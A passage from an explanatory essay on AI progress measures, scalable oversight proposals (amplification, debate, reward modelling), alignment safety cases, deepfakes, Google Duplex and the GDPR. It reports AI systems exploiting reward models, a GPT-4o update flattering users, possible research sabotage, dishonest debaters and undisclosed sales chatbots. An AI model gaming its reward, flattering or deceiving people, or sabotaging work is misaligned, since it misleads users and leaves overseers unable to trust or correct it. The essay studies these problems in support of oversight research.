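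Further training made these models follow requests, which led to ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of today's leading models combine these steps with software that lets them use tools and work on a task for hours. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of using what a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data.

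### The pace in late 2026

Pachocki's post also included OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. Because the probabilities multiply from token to token, a model at 0.76 would give the correct text of a 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

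Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Moving from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. Kaplan's result implies that progress should slow, because cutting a shrinking number by the same percentage yields smaller and smaller gains. Compute has not begun to grow seven times faster, so better training methods probably account for much of the change. Plotting the scores against training compute, as Raschka wanted, would help to show whether they do.

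The exact size of the acceleration calls for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens were longer, each would have been harder to predict, and the scores could understate the progress made in 2024. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The measure also leaves out everything after pretraining. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 despite being far more capable, because OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from later training and reasoning.

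METR measures a finished model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the horizon in METR's original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. METR's estimate for GPT-2 was two seconds.

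Completing a task half the time is a low standard for many jobs. In February 2026 the leading model had a time horizon of 14 and a half hours by this standard, but only about an hour at an 80 per cent success rate. The long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

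Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was between GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, and the best models of early 2025, whose horizon was about an hour. It cannot explain the faster growth since then, which has all been on longer tasks.

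Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check, and AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

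## Safety proposals, convincing fakes and regulation

As AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, people become less able to judge the results. Methods for supervising AI on such tasks are called scalable oversight, and all three safety papers on the episode's reading list proposed one. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Krueger thought these methods were the main advance in safety research in 2018. He was not neutral, since he had co-written the paper on reward modelling during an internship at DeepMind. He also thought "unrestricted adversarial examples" were worth watching. These are inputs of any kind that an attacker designs to make a network fail, whereas earlier research had mostly studied tiny changes to ordinary pictures.

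### Amplification

Some tasks are too complex for a person to demonstrate a good answer or recognise one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An AI system that imitated human opinions might copy poor judgments, and one that learned from results would have to wait about ten years for each result.

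Their method, iterated amplification, gives the person several copies of the model as assistants. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs more, which passengers each design would serve badly and what could go wrong. The copies answer these, and the person combines their answers into a verdict. The model then trains to produce that verdict directly from the original question. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can use it to answer harder questions in the next round.

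At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work without its help. The model first learns to answer the questions that the person can answer alone, then those that need to be split once, and so on. To save the person's time, a second network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, a rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to find where an item would be after up to 63 moves. To find an item's position after 12 moves, the program would split the question into where the item would be after six moves and then where an item starting from there would be after six more. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as a network given the correct answers. Ordinary training needed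 tens of millions of correct answers, but amplification called on the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem.

The main objection is that many important questions may not split into parts that someone can answer separately. The experiments cannot settle this because the researchers, as they acknowledged, chose problems known to divide neatly. They replied that splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10 per cent better than one, the model has something to learn from, and the process can repeat. They also noted that organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics, which copies of a model should not have.

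That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that mistakes do not build up faster than the gains. If a model were right about a single move 99 per cent of the time and its errors simply accumulated, it would be right about all 32 moves only 72 per cent of the time. Companies eventually learn of many of their mistakes from customers or accounts, whereas amplification is meant for questions that have no such outside check.

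OpenAI tried a related approach to summarising books in 2021. A model summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries, so that a reviewer could judge each step without reading the whole book. About 5 per cent of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, and most were clearly worse. AI agents now often divide work among copies of a model, but usually to get more done rather than to help a person supervise the work.

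### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information. Each system trains to win, usually against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did.

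Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first says the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to hear everything about both places, because each debater has an incentive to raise the point that most damages the other's case. A debater that changes its answer partway through, for example from Alaska to Hawaii, loses.

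The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A counting problem shows why this might be true. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Asked how many are in each half of the range, the liar might say 95 in the lower half and 75 in the upper. The upper half has only 73, so the honest debater challenges it, and the liar must divide that half again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 rounds would be enough.

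Irving and colleagues described this advantage using computational complexity. A judge with limited time who sees one proposed answer can solve problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve problems in the class PSPACE, which covers any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters are not perfect, and the researchers presented this result as an analogy.

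They also ran an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six of a picture's bright pixels. When these were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a false one. The players took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels in total instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

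The liar had to choose one false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent, because the liar could switch to whichever wrong answer best fit the pixels. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 looks much like an 8 with a piece missing, and the honest player could not reveal the dark space where that piece would be.

The experiment supports the idea that an opponent can expose selective use of evidence. It provides little evidence about arguments in words, because neither player could lie about a pixel. The players were also search programs that could test their moves on the judge in advance, rather than trained debaters.

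### Can people judge a debate?

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they already wanted to believe. They suggested using several judges, selecting or training good ones, and finding out which questions people judge badly. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) appeared 19 days after the episode and called for research on how human reasoning, emotion and bias affect such methods. Richard Ngo, who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, supported the research but doubted that debates between people would reveal much about debaters far more capable than any person.

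Early results with people were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing two people argue for different answers, and 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and using the most convincing one, and this made the judges more accurate.

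In these studies the debaters' advantage over the judge was access to the story, not greater ability. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied differences in ability by having weaker models oversee stronger ones. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, it succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate and less than 14 per cent of the time in three other tests, including one that involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Even debate was not nearly reliable enough to depend on.

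*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested the judges' biases by keeping a debater's evidence and conclusion fixed and varying the style of reasoning that connected them. As its title states, the paper concludes that these biases compromise debate. Training rewards whatever sways the judge, so if style can do that, a debater may learn to argue in a persuasive style instead of learning to be honest.

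Another objection applies even to an unbiased judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described dishonest arguments with so many steps that neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, and the judge has no good reason to believe a general complaint.

Theorists have made some progress on this. The original theory allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which honesty can win with a manageable amount, even against a liar with far more. In 2025 they and others proposed that one debater break a claim into parts while the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. This deals with hidden mistakes as long as the answer does not depend on tiny changes in those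 estimates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, found that the amount a judge must read can grow by only a fixed amount each time the problem doubles in size. These results assume idealised judges, so they do not address the biases of real ones.

### Reward modelling

The DeepMind proposal was the closest of the three to methods already in use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. People judge examples of an AI system's behaviour, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The system then trains by reinforcement learning to score highly with the reward model, which can rate far more attempts than people could.

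In the most common version, people compare two answers, A and B. The reward model gives them scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73 per cent. If people choose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

This works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. That is often true, but an unaided person would struggle to judge a large computer network or a change to an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues therefore suggested using systems trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. To help people judge a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, assistant systems could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can judge a plot summary more easily than a whole novel, so they can train the assistant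 systems first.

The most important objection is that a system may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as OpenAI's boat-racing program exploited its points. Leike and colleagues called this possibly the method's greatest weakness. In an Atari experiment they described, researchers stopped updating a reward model and used it to train a new program. The program's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

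Their main remedy was to keep collecting human judgments during training, so that people could notice a trick and rate it poorly. This had worked in several simple settings, but it requires people to recognise the trick. Assistants might help them do so, although the researchers left open whether an assistant's small errors would lead to larger ones in the system it helped to train. They also set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

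Reward models soon became a standard part of training chatbots. In 2022 OpenAI used one to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and people preferred a small version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", introduced the same year, replaced many of the human judgments with judgments from a model following written principles.

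The predicted weakness also appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Users had judged the answers sincerely, but what they liked in the moment was a poor measure of what would help them.

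There has been less progress on using assistants to judge harder tasks. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Reviewers who used it did better than those without it 60 per cent of the time, but it also reported some problems that did not exist. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. Those tasks do not need a reward model, but this approach does not help with the tasks scalable oversight was designed for.

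### How far to trust alignment now

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. Before relying on debate, the developer would have to show that the system is good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the company can tolerate its occasional errors. The second claim is the hardest to establish, given the evidence about judges. Governments continue to fund such work. For example, Australia's industry department supported *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the country's AI Safety Institute.

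No leading company can yet make a case that strong for its current models. In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

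This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. Alignment training has made chatbots much more useful and usually better behaved, but METR's judgment implies that this training is not yet the reason the risk of catastrophe is low.

### Deepfakes

Krueger and Yampolskiy also discussed whether AI was advancing too fast for people to keep up with its effects on security. According to the Alignment Newsletter, they were encouraged that researchers had begun to accept that their work affected security. Deepfakes were the most visible example of such effects. The name came from a Reddit user who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces added.

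The early face-swapping programs used one network to reduce any face to a short list of numbers, which mostly captured its expression and angle. Two more networks, one for each person, learned to rebuild faces from those numbers. Rebuilding a video of the first person with the second person's network produced a video of the second person's face making the first person's movements. Training usually took hundreds of pictures and many hours.

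Today a single photograph or a few seconds of speech can be enough to make a convincing fake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues but were all fakes. Fake sexual images remain a major problem. In January 2026 xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to undress women in photographs.

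The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Political deepfakes are harder to regulate because the Constitution protects speech. Many states have passed laws on them, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election content.

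The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach by requiring disclosure. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally say that it is artificial, though the duties are lighter for art and satire. Companies that provide AI generators must add marks that software can detect. The Act set these rules to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. Labels will help honest users more than they hinder criminals, who can ignore the rules or use software that adds no mark.

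### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google played recordings of its assistant Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

The demonstration also made the system look more independent than it was. Google told the *New York Times* in 2019 that people in call centres made about a quarter of the calls and intervened in about 15 per cent of the calls that Duplex began. Google still uses the technology, and in November 2025 it introduced a service that telephones shops to ask about prices and stock. The service announces at the start of each call that it is automated.

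Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 on an experiment in which a chatbot made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as much as skilled employees when it did not disclose that it was a machine, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when it said so at the start. Customers may reasonably want to know whether they are dealing with someone who can understand their situation or take responsibility for a promise, although disclosure arguably harms them if it makes them reject a good offer out of prejudice. Requiring every company to disclose also keeps honest companies from losing business to the rest.

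California passed a disclosure law in September 2018, but it covers only bots that operate online and deceive people to sell something or influence a vote, so it would not have applied to Duplex's calls. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty was also due to start in August 2026, and the Commission's proposed delay did not cover it.

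### The GDPR and the "right to explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

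Scholars disagreed about whether people can also demand an explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the law would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the law mentions explaining a particular decision only in its introductory text, which is not binding. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean just a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is hardly meaningful if it does not help someone contest a decision.

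The EU's Court of Justice has since largely agreed with the broader reading. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee approve the result. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, though the company could ask a court or regulator to weigh its trade secrets against her rights.

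This kind of explanation is fairly easy to give for a credit score based on a few factors, but much harder for a large neural network, whose developers may not know why it produced a particular answer. A language model can give a plausible reason when asked, but that reason may not be what determined its answer.
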